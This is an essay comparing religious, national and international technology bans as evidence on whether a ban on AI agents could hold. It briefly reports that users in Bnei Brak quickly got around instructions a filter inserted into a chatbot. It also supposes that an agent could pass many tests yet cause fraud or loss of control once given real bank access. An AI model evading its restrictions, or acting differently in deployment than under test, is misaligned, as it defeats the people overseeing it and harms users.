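*Negotiating agency* (Neriya-Ben Shahar, 2017) compared Amish and Haredi women. Assistants from each community recruited women through acquaintances and gave questionnaires to 40 Amish women in Lancaster County and 42 Haredi women in Israel. Almost all of them (97% of the Amish and 95% of the Haredi women) said that browsing the internet was not in keeping with their community's values. Yet half the Haredi women had used the internet, mostly for work, compared with a fifth of the Amish women. The samples were small and not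 random, and some women may have hidden their internet use even though the questionnaires were anonymous. But the two groups held similar opinions and behaved very differently, which suggests that conviction matters less than whether people need the technology to earn a living.

The history of Haredi bans suggests the same conclusion. Rabbis at first forbade the internet completely, then allowed filtered access on home computers as more people needed it for work and daily life. Few people need a television to earn a living, and according to The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*, the ban on television was more successful.

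The rabbis took a firmer position on smartphones. They organised the Rabbinical Committee for Communications, which worked with Israel's three major mobile carriers to create the kosher phone, a handset that makes calls but blocks messages, video, radio and the internet. The committee and the carriers also reserved ranges of numbers for these phones, so anyone who sees a number can tell whether it belongs to a kosher phone.

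The committee could bargain with the carriers because it influenced which of them a very large group of Haredi customers would choose. The Jerusalem Post's *Kosher cellphone service faces day of reckoning* reports that the resulting arrangement, which critics call a monopoly, gave the committee strong leverage over the business.

Schools do much of the enforcing. Many ask parents for a kosher number when they enrol a child, and a family without one risks losing the place. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, by Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann, analyses the numbers as a surveillance tool that leaders use to identify members with unauthorised phones. In the penalty formula, the number raises the chance of detection with almost no effort, and the possible loss of a school place makes the penalty severe. Parents can still hide a second phone, but they can't give its number to the school.

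This system would be much weaker if people could keep a kosher number after switching to a smartphone. In 2021, Israel's communications ministry introduced a reform that would have allowed this. *Haredi Society and the Internet* (Black, 2022) reports that the reform would also have made the committee's decisions more transparent, and that Haredi leaders called it "a more serious threat than the Holocaust". Israel National News reported that the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, defended it by saying that "no one should be forced to do anything".

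Hendel approved the change for users over 18, starting after Passover in 2022, according to The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines*. That August, the High Court postponed it by several months with an interim order. The government was about to leave office, and JPPI, a policy institute that supported the reform, judged in *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim* that the delay effectively killed it. Breuer's *'Kosher cell phone' bill passes major hurdle in Knesset* describes a bill that would write the committee's control over some 500,000 users into law. In 2026, the committee was still deciding which numbers kosher phones could call, one carrier told The Jerusalem Post.

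The kosher phone has lasted about two decades because of conviction, but also because carriers wanted customers, schools could turn children away and the state left the special numbers in place. The right to keep a number would hardly have threatened the system if most users had been content with their phones.

### Rulings on AI

Hasidim are Haredi Jews who belong to movements with their own spiritual leaders, and each movement can make rules for its followers. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, rabbis of the Skver movement prohibited AI altogether, JTA reported. Twenty-five prominent Haredi rabbis signed a public ban on AI chatbots in June 2023, according to Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia*.

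More recent rulings distinguish between uses. In mid-2025, the Karlin-Stolin movement forbade teenagers to use AI on their own. According to Israel National News, adults may use it briefly to find specific, necessary information, but not for entertainment, and they should not ask it for rulings on Jewish law. The rule for adults is harder to enforce, because a parent can see whether a child is using a chatbot but nobody can easily check whether an adult's question was necessary.

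In February 2026, the rabbis of the Gur movement forbade any dialogue with AI, even for work, and ruled out customer services that use it. Israel National News reports that they allow some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, if a supervising centre approves them and they don't allow open-ended conversation. The rabbis' letter warned that people had found in AI "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to talking with it.

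Gur followers would therefore refuse some of the AI tools that opponents of AI agents want to keep. A bookkeeper who asks a chatbot to draft a payment is using AI as a tool, but she breaks the Gur rule by talking to it. Software that paid her invoices without conversation might be easier to approve. The Gur rabbis want to protect faith and family life, and for that purpose whether a machine converses matters more than whether it acts. Their ruling shows that a community can permit some uses of AI and forbid others, but not that it would choose to keep tools and forbid agents.

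Refusing a technology can also become harder as other people adopt it. A Gur customer can avoid buying an AI agent, but he can't stop businesses from using one to deal with him. If his bank replaces its telephone staff with AI, he has to break the ban on automated customer service, find another bank or do without help.

More than a dozen Haredi leaders met in Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January 2026. They planned a communal fast and an effort to ban or block services that let people consult AI by text message, which work even on phones without a browser. Keene interviewed three of those present for *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, which also recalls a much larger gathering in 2012, when some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear warnings about the internet. Leaders first wanted a total ban but settled for filters.

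*The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that no central authority can bind all Haredim and that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood plan. In May, the leader of the Satmar movement told his followers to avoid phones with preinstalled AI applications and warned that even kosher phones could give access to harmful material.

There is little sign that the early bans worked. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026) reports an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, in which 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week and two thirds asked it about Jewish law. An informal survey may well over-represent people who are already online, but even a much lower share would mean widespread use. The founder of an organisation that filters devices for Haredi Jews admitted that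 it could not yet control AI effectively.

*The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) reports similar problems in Israel. At a public computer centre in the Haredi city of Bnei Brak, a strict filter inserted instructions into the chatbot to keep it off forbidden subjects, but they took only a few minutes to get around. A man from a very conservative community said that some of his friends had removed their filters altogether because the filters made AI less useful for work, so an attempt to limit AI had weakened an older limit on the internet.

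The kosher phone gave the rabbis a way to control phone use, because a few carriers issued all the numbers and schools could check them. AI reached people through many devices and services, some of which the community already allowed. The committee can still block the telephone numbers of AI services on kosher lines, but it has no similar power over an office computer.

Amish churches have mostly affected their members' use of AI through rules on devices. For *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, German (2026) visited a family in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones and filtered internet access. The father, a minister, had used a chatbot to help write his wife a Valentine's note. His 21-year-old son needed to research an excavating machine for his employer and had no computer at hand, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip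 phone and asked the artificial voice about it.

Few Amish people seem to use generative AI. A local expert estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people. They mostly use it to improve emails, review contracts and track production, and a person still acts on the results.

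### Do these groups depend on everyone else?

A common objection is that the Amish and Haredim can refuse technology only because other people don't. This is true of defence. The Amish are pacifists whom the American military protects, and most Haredi men in Israel have avoided military service through an exemption for religious students that is now in dispute. Neither group has to fear conquest by a rival with better technology, so their experience is almost no help in judging whether a country could refuse AI agents while its enemies used them.

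Amish patients go to modern hospitals, and Amish workshops buy or adapt tools that outsiders developed. With this outside help, the Amish give up less by refusing other technologies.

Members can also leave, and many of those who would find the rules hardest to bear do so. The Amish lose up to 15% of their children this way, and those who join have chosen the rules as adults. People who leave may lose their families, so not everyone who stays is enthusiastic about the rules. Still, a state that banned agents could not count on people having agreed to the ban.

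The best reply to the objection is that even if an army protects these communities, they still have to earn a living in open markets. Amish builders bid against firms whose workers all have smartphones, and the furniture maker sells mainly to outsiders, who can shop elsewhere if he answers too slowly. *Gender, Religion, and New Media* (Neriya Ben Shahar and Lev-On) found that many Haredi women work with computers in secular-owned companies.

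The reply has limits because Amish firms have some advantages that other firms lack, including a reputation for craftsmanship and an exemption from American Social Security taxes for many Amish employers and workers. They also keep much of the benefit of the technologies they refuse by using substitutes, such as hired drivers to take construction crews to sites and compressed air to run saws. Competition has tested whether a business can survive with these substitutes, which is easier than surviving without transport or power.

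The nearest substitute for an AI agent is an AI tool. If a person with a drafting assistant can do nearly as much as an agent, refusing agents may resemble the Amish practice of hiring drivers instead of buying cars. If agents are much cheaper or faster, it will be more like refusing the internet, where Haredi leaders gave way within a few years. Online trade has since become central to the economy of American Haredi communities, and leaders there told Keene that AI would eventually become an unavoidable part of it.

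## National histories: guns, nuclear power, modified crops and supersonic flight

Unlike a church, a government can impose a ban on people who never agreed to it. National bans therefore show whether restraint can last without consent, but only if the banned technology would have made money.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known story of a country giving up a powerful technology comes from *Giving Up the Gun*, a book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, summarises its argument. Portuguese sailors brought two guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths quickly learned to copy them. By 1575, one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle. But after the Tokugawa family took power as shoguns (military rulers) in 1603, Japan began to go back to swords, spears and bows. The government monopolised gun-making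 and permitted very little of it, probably mainly because the samurai, the hereditary warriors, hated facing peasants who had learned to shoot in a short time. Japan rearmed only after American warships under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853.

Perrin drew a lesson from this for controlling nuclear weapons. An essay from the Nippon Foundation quotes his view that Japan's experiment should be "a model for the whole world".

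Most historians of Japan reject Perrin's story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reviews their findings and names David Howell among the foreign scholars who have refuted it. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. The 955 households in the villages of Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a great rebellion in 1637–38, the lord of one domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back almost as soon as he took office.

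The dates don't fit either. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century after the supposed renunciation began. Their output fell to about 500 a year by the end of the century.

Howell argues that for much of the period, people thought of guns as farm implements for frightening or killing animals that damaged crops. Samurai studied marksmanship as a martial art, and the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a salvo. In *Tools and regalia*, Galindo García (2026) describes guns as a common and domesticated part of life whose role depended on the owner's position.

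Guns largely fell out of military use in Japan because there were few battles left to fight. In 1979, Watt doubted that a long peace in a closed, feudal country could prove Perrin's point about controlling technology. The Tokugawa defeated their last major rivals in 1615 and restricted foreign contact in the 1630s, after which the lords had little reason to buy military guns. Low demand would probably have caused most of the decline even without restrictions on guns. Those restrictions may have contributed indirectly by helping to keep the peace, since the shoguns also used them to stop rival lords from arming for another war.

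The example still shows a limit on one use of guns, since peasants could shoot boar but not their neighbours. According to Enomoto, peasants who rose up against their lord fired guns as signals and hardly ever at people, and lords mostly refrained from shooting at them. Both sides had guns and serious grievances, so they had real temptation to shoot.

Several authorities enforced this limit. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Domains kept registers of guns, but villages decided day to day who could have one. When one man asked to keep using his gun for another year, his village judged him selfish and gave it to somebody it trusted more.

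The limit on using guns against people lasted roughly two centuries, with rare exceptions such as the rebellion of 1637–38. It weakened in the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some became armed outlaws. From the 1840s, villagers increasingly treated their own guns as weapons, and some formed patrols.

This is closer to refusing AI agents while keeping AI tools than Perrin's version is, because the same guns had both permitted and forbidden uses. It also suggests that such a limit can last if the people who grant permission know the users well, though a few dozen guns are easier to track than software.

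The long peace also weakened Japan militarily. Japanese rulers knew about flintlocks, a newer type of gun, from 1643 but never adopted them widely. Japan rearmed once foreign warships threatened it. This supports Dafoe's argument that restraint is hard to keep when a stronger rival appears, but it is little evidence of whether people can keep it under constant competition.

### Austria's unused power station

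Austria refused nuclear power after paying for a power station. By 1978 the plant at Zwentendorf, 35 kilometres west of Vienna, was ready to start. After protests that included a hunger strike outside parliament, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky agreed to hold a referendum. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* gives the result as 1,606,308 votes against the plant, or 50.47%. If about 15,000 of those voters had voted for it instead, the plant would have opened. Some of the votes against it were probably votes against Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost.

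Parliament passed a law that December with a narrow title, which Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998) translates as "Forbidding Electricity Production from Nuclear Fission". Austria's three research reactors kept running, and the one in Vienna still does. Hospitals continued to use radioactive materials to diagnose and treat patients. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, also stayed in Austria.

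At first, many powerful people hoped to undo the decision. The energy companies that owned Zwentendorf kept it in working condition, with 200 employees, until 1985, and politicians kept arguing about it. But the law required the government to consult the public before taking any step towards building nuclear plants, according to Nonument, so supporters couldn't quietly reopen the matter. *After the referendum*, a history on the plant's website, reports that the owners agreed to liquidate the company in March 1985 and that the whole project cost 14 billion schillings, or just over €1 billion.

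The Chernobyl disaster came a year later, in April 1986, and after it the country broadly agreed in opposing nuclear power. Parliament wrote the ban into a constitutional law in 1999. The refusal began with a tiny majority, but it has lasted for 48 years and become stronger, because the procedure protected it while opinion was divided and an accident abroad then united the country behind it.

Zwentendorf would have been worth running financially, because its owners had already paid to build it and a finished nuclear plant is fairly cheap to run. German reactors of the same design operated until 2011. The ban on further plants probably cost Austria less than keeping Zwentendorf closed, because high construction costs discouraged nearly all of western Europe from ordering new reactors after the 1980s. Austria also had an unusually good substitute in its rivers, which supply more than half its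 electricity, though its utilities also built a coal-fired station near Zwentendorf.

### Germany, Italy and Belgium

Other countries had to close reactors that were already supplying customers. The more electricity they got from these reactors, the harder it was to keep to the plan to close them.

| Country | Decision to refuse | Nuclear share of electricity beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
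| Austria | Referendum in 1978 | None | Constitutional ban since 1999 |
| Italy | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | About 5% | Last reactors closed in 1990; government bill for a revival in 2025 |
| Germany | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | Nearly 30% | Last reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 | More than half | Repeal in 2025; two reactors may run until 2035 |

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new reactors, but about 94% of voters rejected the plan in a referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Giorgia Meloni's government then tried again, and in October 2025 it approved a bill that would let it write new rules for nuclear power.

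Germany changed course on nuclear power more than once. A 2002 law limited how much electricity each reactor could produce before it closed. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed that decision a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. The last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government kept them open through the winter because Russia had cut gas supplies. They closed on 15 April 2023.

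Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but he has not reversed it. The operators were already taking the reactors apart, and demolition crews had blown up both cooling towers at the Gundremmingen plant in October 2025. This destruction makes the exit much harder to reverse than a ban on AI agents would be.

Belgium weakened its nuclear phase-out by granting exceptions. Its 2003 law prohibited new nuclear plants and required each reactor to close after 40 years. As the deadlines approached, parliament gave the three oldest reactors another ten years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government agreed to give the two newest reactors another ten years as well. In May 2025, parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8. By then, five of the seven reactors had closed or were about to close, so the law did change what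 Belgium built and used. But each extension made the next easier to justify, and the repeal mostly formalised the country's existing intention not to finish the phase-out.

The German reactors would have run for longer without the law. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, largely for electricity they could no longer produce and investments that had lost their value. The size of the payment suggests that the plants were still valuable. Belgium's newer reactors would also have run for longer, although age and repair costs might have closed some of the older ones. For new plants, the market may have been a stronger barrier than the law. France allowed nuclear power between 2000 and 2025 but connected only one new reactor to its grid, about twelve years late. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries passed up nuclear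 power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The range is wide partly because it is unclear how much of this was due to the law rather than the market.

### Electricity from across the border

All four countries can import nuclear electricity. Italy buys about a sixth of its electricity from abroad, much of it from France, which gets around two thirds of its own from nuclear plants. Germany became a net importer in 2023, after two decades as a net exporter. Closing its reactors is only part of the reason, because cheap foreign electricity would have attracted buyers in some hours even if the reactors had stayed open. Germany's imports come from many sources, including Danish wind farms and French reactors.

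Austria has tried to remove nuclear power from its electricity imports through accounting. Since 2015, suppliers have had to show where all their electricity comes from, which they do by matching it with certificates, many of them from hydroelectric plants. The official mix contains no nuclear power, but the electricity imported from the Czech Republic still comes partly from reactors, because nobody can separate electricity by origin once it is in the grid.

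This leakage has made refusal easier. Italy has no reactors, but a factory in Milan can stay open on a windless evening by using imported electricity. The risk of an accident also crosses borders. Austrians voted against having a nuclear plant at home, and Austria then spent years opposing the Czech plant at Temelín, where a serious accident could still affect them.

Imported electricity benefits consumers more than it benefits domestic power companies, and imported services would have a similar effect in a country that refused AI agents. An Austrian customer might pay less by hiring a foreign accounting firm that used agents, while an Austrian accountant who had to check every payment would lose the customer. Imports can therefore make a ban less expensive for the public but increase opposition from the firms that have to obey it.

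### Modified crops in the European Union

In October 1998, some European Union governments began blocking new approvals of genetically modified crops, which have DNA altered in a laboratory. The halt lasted until 2004, though the EU never banned the crops altogether. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the EU had broken trade rules by causing undue delays.

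The EU then commonly approved modified crops for import, but still very rarely for planting. MON 810, a maize that produces a substance that kills certain insects, was approved in 1998 and is still the only modified crop that European farmers grow commercially. Most of it grows in Spain. In 2015, the EU let each country forbid planting on grounds such as land use or farm policy, without proving that a crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wallonia, soon did so for all or part of their territory.

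The EU kept many closely related uses of genetic modification. It imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year for animal feed, mostly from modified plants. Shops must label food made from modified crops, but not meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate them. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also mentions human insulin, which is made by microorganisms carrying human genetic sequences. People with diabetes needed insulin, and few objected to microbes that stayed in a factory. Opponents of modified crops worried that the plants would spread in the open and that large seed companies would gain more control over farming.

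The incentive to grow modified crops varied across Europe. Romanian farmers grew modified soya on more than 100,000 hectares in 2006, but had to stop when Romania joined the EU the following year. They then competed with soya imported from countries that still allowed the modified crop. In parts of Spain where the corn borer, an insect, does serious damage, many farmers chose modified maize. So the crops could be profitable in Europe, and the rules did stop some farmers from growing them.

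Elsewhere, low profitability might have had much the same effect as the planting bans. The corn borer is a smaller problem in much of northern Europe, and the region grows relatively little soya. Opposition from shoppers mattered even more. From 1996, British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes. It sold well at first, but they withdrew it in 1999 after public opinion turned against modified food. Food companies have since avoided modified ingredients that would require a label, although the law allows them. Without the bans, European farmers would probably have grown more modified crops for animal feed but only a little more for food.

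Rules on modified crops were easiest to enforce while inspectors could detect the modification. Older methods usually inserted a known piece of foreign DNA that a laboratory could test for. Newer methods, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can make a small change that might also have occurred naturally or through ordinary breeding. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the strict rules also covered gene-edited plants, but laboratories often can't prove that a plant was edited.

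In June 2026, the EU relaxed its rules for plants made with new genomic techniques. Regulation 2026/1388 divides these plants into two categories, according to Regnault-Roger and colleagues. Category 1 plants meet criteria of equivalence to conventional ones and will follow a simpler procedure. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and remain under the rules for modified organisms. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants* reports that category 1 excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the two traits that had dominated the older modified crops. Countries can still forbid planting category 2 crops, but not category 1 crops.

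The new rules will apply from about the middle of 2028, two years after entering into force, so the strict rules still covered gene-edited plants in late 2026.

The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists better competitiveness for farmers and less dependence on imports among the benefits of the change. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) includes a statement that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The refusal had lasted for 28 years when Parliament voted, and much of it remains. It weakened first for the forbidden products that had become hardest to tell from permitted ones.

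### Supersonic flight over the United States

A supersonic airliner is easy to detect because flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people below hear as a loud double bang, or sonic boom. For six months in 1964, military aircraft produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could learn how much noise the public would accept. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes the test as a major cause of the eventual American ban.

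In 1973, the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying over land faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound. Airlines could still fly supersonically over the ocean. Concorde, the British and French airliner, did so between Europe and New York from 1977, but had to slow down before reaching the coast. Military aircraft were exempt, and companies could apply for a special permit to exceed Mach 1 in tests. The FAA granted one to the aircraft maker Hermeus in April 2026, about three months after the company applied.

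The ban on ordinary supersonic flights has held for more than half a century, with hardly any violations. A single agency licenses the aircraft and pilots, a supersonic flight can be heard for miles, and an airline can't hide a passenger service, so the chance of detection in the penalty formula is close to one. The FAA therefore didn't need most airlines to believe in the ban, or fines large enough to make up for offenders it missed.

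The temptation was weak for most of that time. Congress had cancelled funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban, partly because of its cost. Concorde burned so much fuel per passenger that only the national airlines of the two countries that built it bought any. It retired in 2003 without a successor, even though its ocean routes were legal. In 1979 and 1980, the American airline Braniff flew Concorde below the speed of sound between Washington and Dallas, often with many empty seats, before dropping the route.

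The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, allowed supersonic passenger flights over land. Its Tupolev Tu-144 began a regular service between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan, in November 1977. The service ended about seven months later, after 55 passenger flights. The aircraft was unreliable, so its failure doesn't prove that a better one would have failed too. Still, even without the ban, supersonic airliners very likely wouldn't have been profitable enough to become common over the United States in the 1970s and 1980s.

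It is harder to be sure what happened after that. The ban made supersonic aircraft less profitable because manufacturers couldn't count on selling them for busy routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Companies therefore had less reason to spend money on quieter or more efficient designs. A ban that costs little at first may discourage the research that would have made the banned technology more valuable.

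Companies eventually did some of that research. Under certain weather conditions, the boom from an aircraft flying a little faster than sound at high altitude can bend upward and never reach the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated this with its XB-1 test aircraft in early 2025, using a special permit. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises government documents, the order gave the agency 180 days, which ended in early December 2025.

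The FAA missed that date by about seven months. On 2 July 2026 it proposed replacing the speed limit with a noise limit. Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026) explains that an aircraft could exceed Mach 1 if its boom added less than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure on the ground. Concorde's boom added nearly 2 pounds. The public had until 17 August to comment. Daleo's *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (2026) notes that the agency still has to settle separate limits on noise during take-off and landing. It hopes to finish by mid-2027. The ban remains in force until a final rule replaces it, unless Congress acts first.

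The FAA's reason for the change would appeal to opponents of a ban on AI agents. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that the agency calls the ban "outdated" in its proposal because aircraft can now fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. People objected to noise rather than speed itself, and a speed limit was a simple way to prevent the noise. The EU made a similar change when it decided to judge some gene-edited plants by their final genetic make-up instead of the method that produced them.

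A ban on AI agents would also prohibit a method, acting without approval, in order to prevent harms such as fraud and loss of control. Once developers could show that some agents avoided those harms, they would have a strong case for an exception. Supporters of the ban could answer that these harms are harder to test for than a sonic boom, which a microphone can measure in seconds, because an agent that behaves well in a thousand tests may still cause harm when it has a real bank login.

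## International and professional bans in weapons and medicine

Treaties can extend a ban to foreign rivals if enough countries join and comply, and scientists have tried to do the same through professional rules. Several of these limits cover only part of a family of technologies. Armies gave up lasers designed to blind people but kept lasers that guide bombs, and doctors may edit a patient's genes but not those of an embryo that will become a child.

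### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, but a strong enough beam can also destroy part of a person's retina. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed an international resolution that would have declared it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for a ban and took part in the negotiations.

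By 1995, blinding laser weapons were almost on the market. Human Rights Watch (1995) reported that Norinco, a Chinese company, had exhibited a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised that it could injure eyes. On 31 August, the United States approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser. The laser was mainly meant to disable enemy sights, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away.

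At a meeting that January, only the American government had opposed a treaty outright. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that the American delegate argued that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would outweigh "any arguable humanitarian benefits". On 1 September, the day after the contract, the Defense Department announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind and would support a treaty. It cancelled the rifle laser in early October, and delegates in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October.

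Political pressure, including a letter from 51 members of Congress, helped change the American position. Blinding lasers were also small and likely to spread quickly, so American soldiers could soon have faced them. Armies lost little by giving them up, because none depended on them yet and soldiers could still legally shoot enemy combatants. Some opponents of the ban had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

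The hardest part was writing a ban that did not cover other lasers. Sweden had proposed forbidding the use of laser beams to damage people's eyesight. Britain and the United States worried that a soldier who accidentally blinded somebody with a range-finder could face a war crimes charge. The final text therefore bans a kind of weapon, lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". For all other lasers, governments only have to take feasible precautions, such as training.

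The phrase about combat functions closed a loophole. An earlier draft covered weapons "specifically designed" to blind, which the French delegation took to mean weapons with no other purpose. On that reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving a blinding laser a second use.

Another loophole is that the protocol excuses blindness that is a side effect of using a laser against optical equipment. A laser aimed at binoculars does not affect the binoculars, but it blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that this would be deliberate blinding and therefore illegal, though a government could try to read the text differently.

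The protocol has no inspectors. It bans countries from transferring the weapons but not from producing them, because four countries objected that a production ban would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Even so, Norinco had apparently withdrawn its laser by 1996, and there has been no confirmed case since then of an army using a banned laser to blind enemy soldiers. A large breach would be hard to hide because eye doctors would see the injuries.

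Armies have kept a close substitute for blinding lasers, the dazzler, which temporarily overwhelms a person's sight. American troops used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one, so a soldier who uses a dazzler carelessly can do the same harm as the banned weapon. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted three decades, but armies have been only modestly tempted to break it.

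Human Rights Watch has since presented the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons. A similar rule for office software could ban products designed to make payments without approval while still allowing the underlying models. It would affect companies that sell such products but have less effect on agents that people build themselves. The laser protocol doesn't face this problem because blinding lasers have to be made in factories.

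### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Countries may keep the same germs for medicine, research and defence if the types and quantities have a peaceful justification. The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory needs live anthrax to test a vaccine against it, and a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for bombs.

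The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Under the convention, a country can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President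 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

Permitted research gave the Soviet programme cover. A vaccine industry needs the same kinds of buildings, equipment and microbiologists, so seeing them would not have exposed the programme, and no outsider had the right to go in and ask questions. In the penalty formula, the probability of detection was close to zero.

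Distrust may have mattered as well. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed it. That is a convenient excuse for someone who made such weapons, but it also fits what the assurance game predicts for rivals that can't check on each other.

The chemical weapons treaty shows how inspectors can help verify a ban. China declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997, and more than 500 inspections had verified its dismantling by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. China also says it has never had an active biological weapons programme. The United States disputes this, and no inspectorate exists to settle the dispute.

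American officials have similar suspicions about other countries. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports their assessment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, and The Washington Times (2025) lists their concerns about Russia and Iran. These are one government's judgements, based partly on secret evidence.

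Countries tried during the 1990s to negotiate a binding agreement to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A new working group began in 2022 and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of a draft by August 2026. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and only five working days of negotiation remained, from 7 to 11 December. The draft would create two advisory bodies and a further group to discuss verification, but it would not send inspectors to check compliance.

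Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, nevertheless thinks the convention has played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. He may be right, but germs are also poor weapons for most armies. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, so many of the countries that kept to the convention probably gave up little.

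A ban on AI agents would have the same weakness if it depended on the purpose a model was used for. The same model can serve as a tool or an agent, so an inspector would have to see which commands and logins a firm had given it and compare the bank's records with what the staff had approved.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Gene therapy changes cells in a living patient, whose children normally don't inherit the changes. In late 2023, Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to edit the patient's own blood-forming cells. A child born from an edited embryo, however, could pass the change on to later generations. More than 70 countries prohibit this heritable editing.

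The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on medicine and human rights, allows doctors to alter a person's genes to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, but only if they do not aim to change the genes of that person's descendants. Like the laser protocol, the treaty allows some accidental effects to protect the permitted use. About thirty countries have ratified it. Britain and Germany never signed, partly because British officials found it too strict and German officials found it too permissive. Both countries still forbid heritable editing in their own laws.

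In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced at a summit in Hong Kong that he had edited the genes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, while they were embryos. He had used CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Most scientists reacted with anger, partly because doctors already had safer ways to prevent HIV infection. A court later revealed that a third edited child had been born. It sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time.

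Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The punishment was severe, but it came after the births, and nobody can undo his changes to the children's genes.

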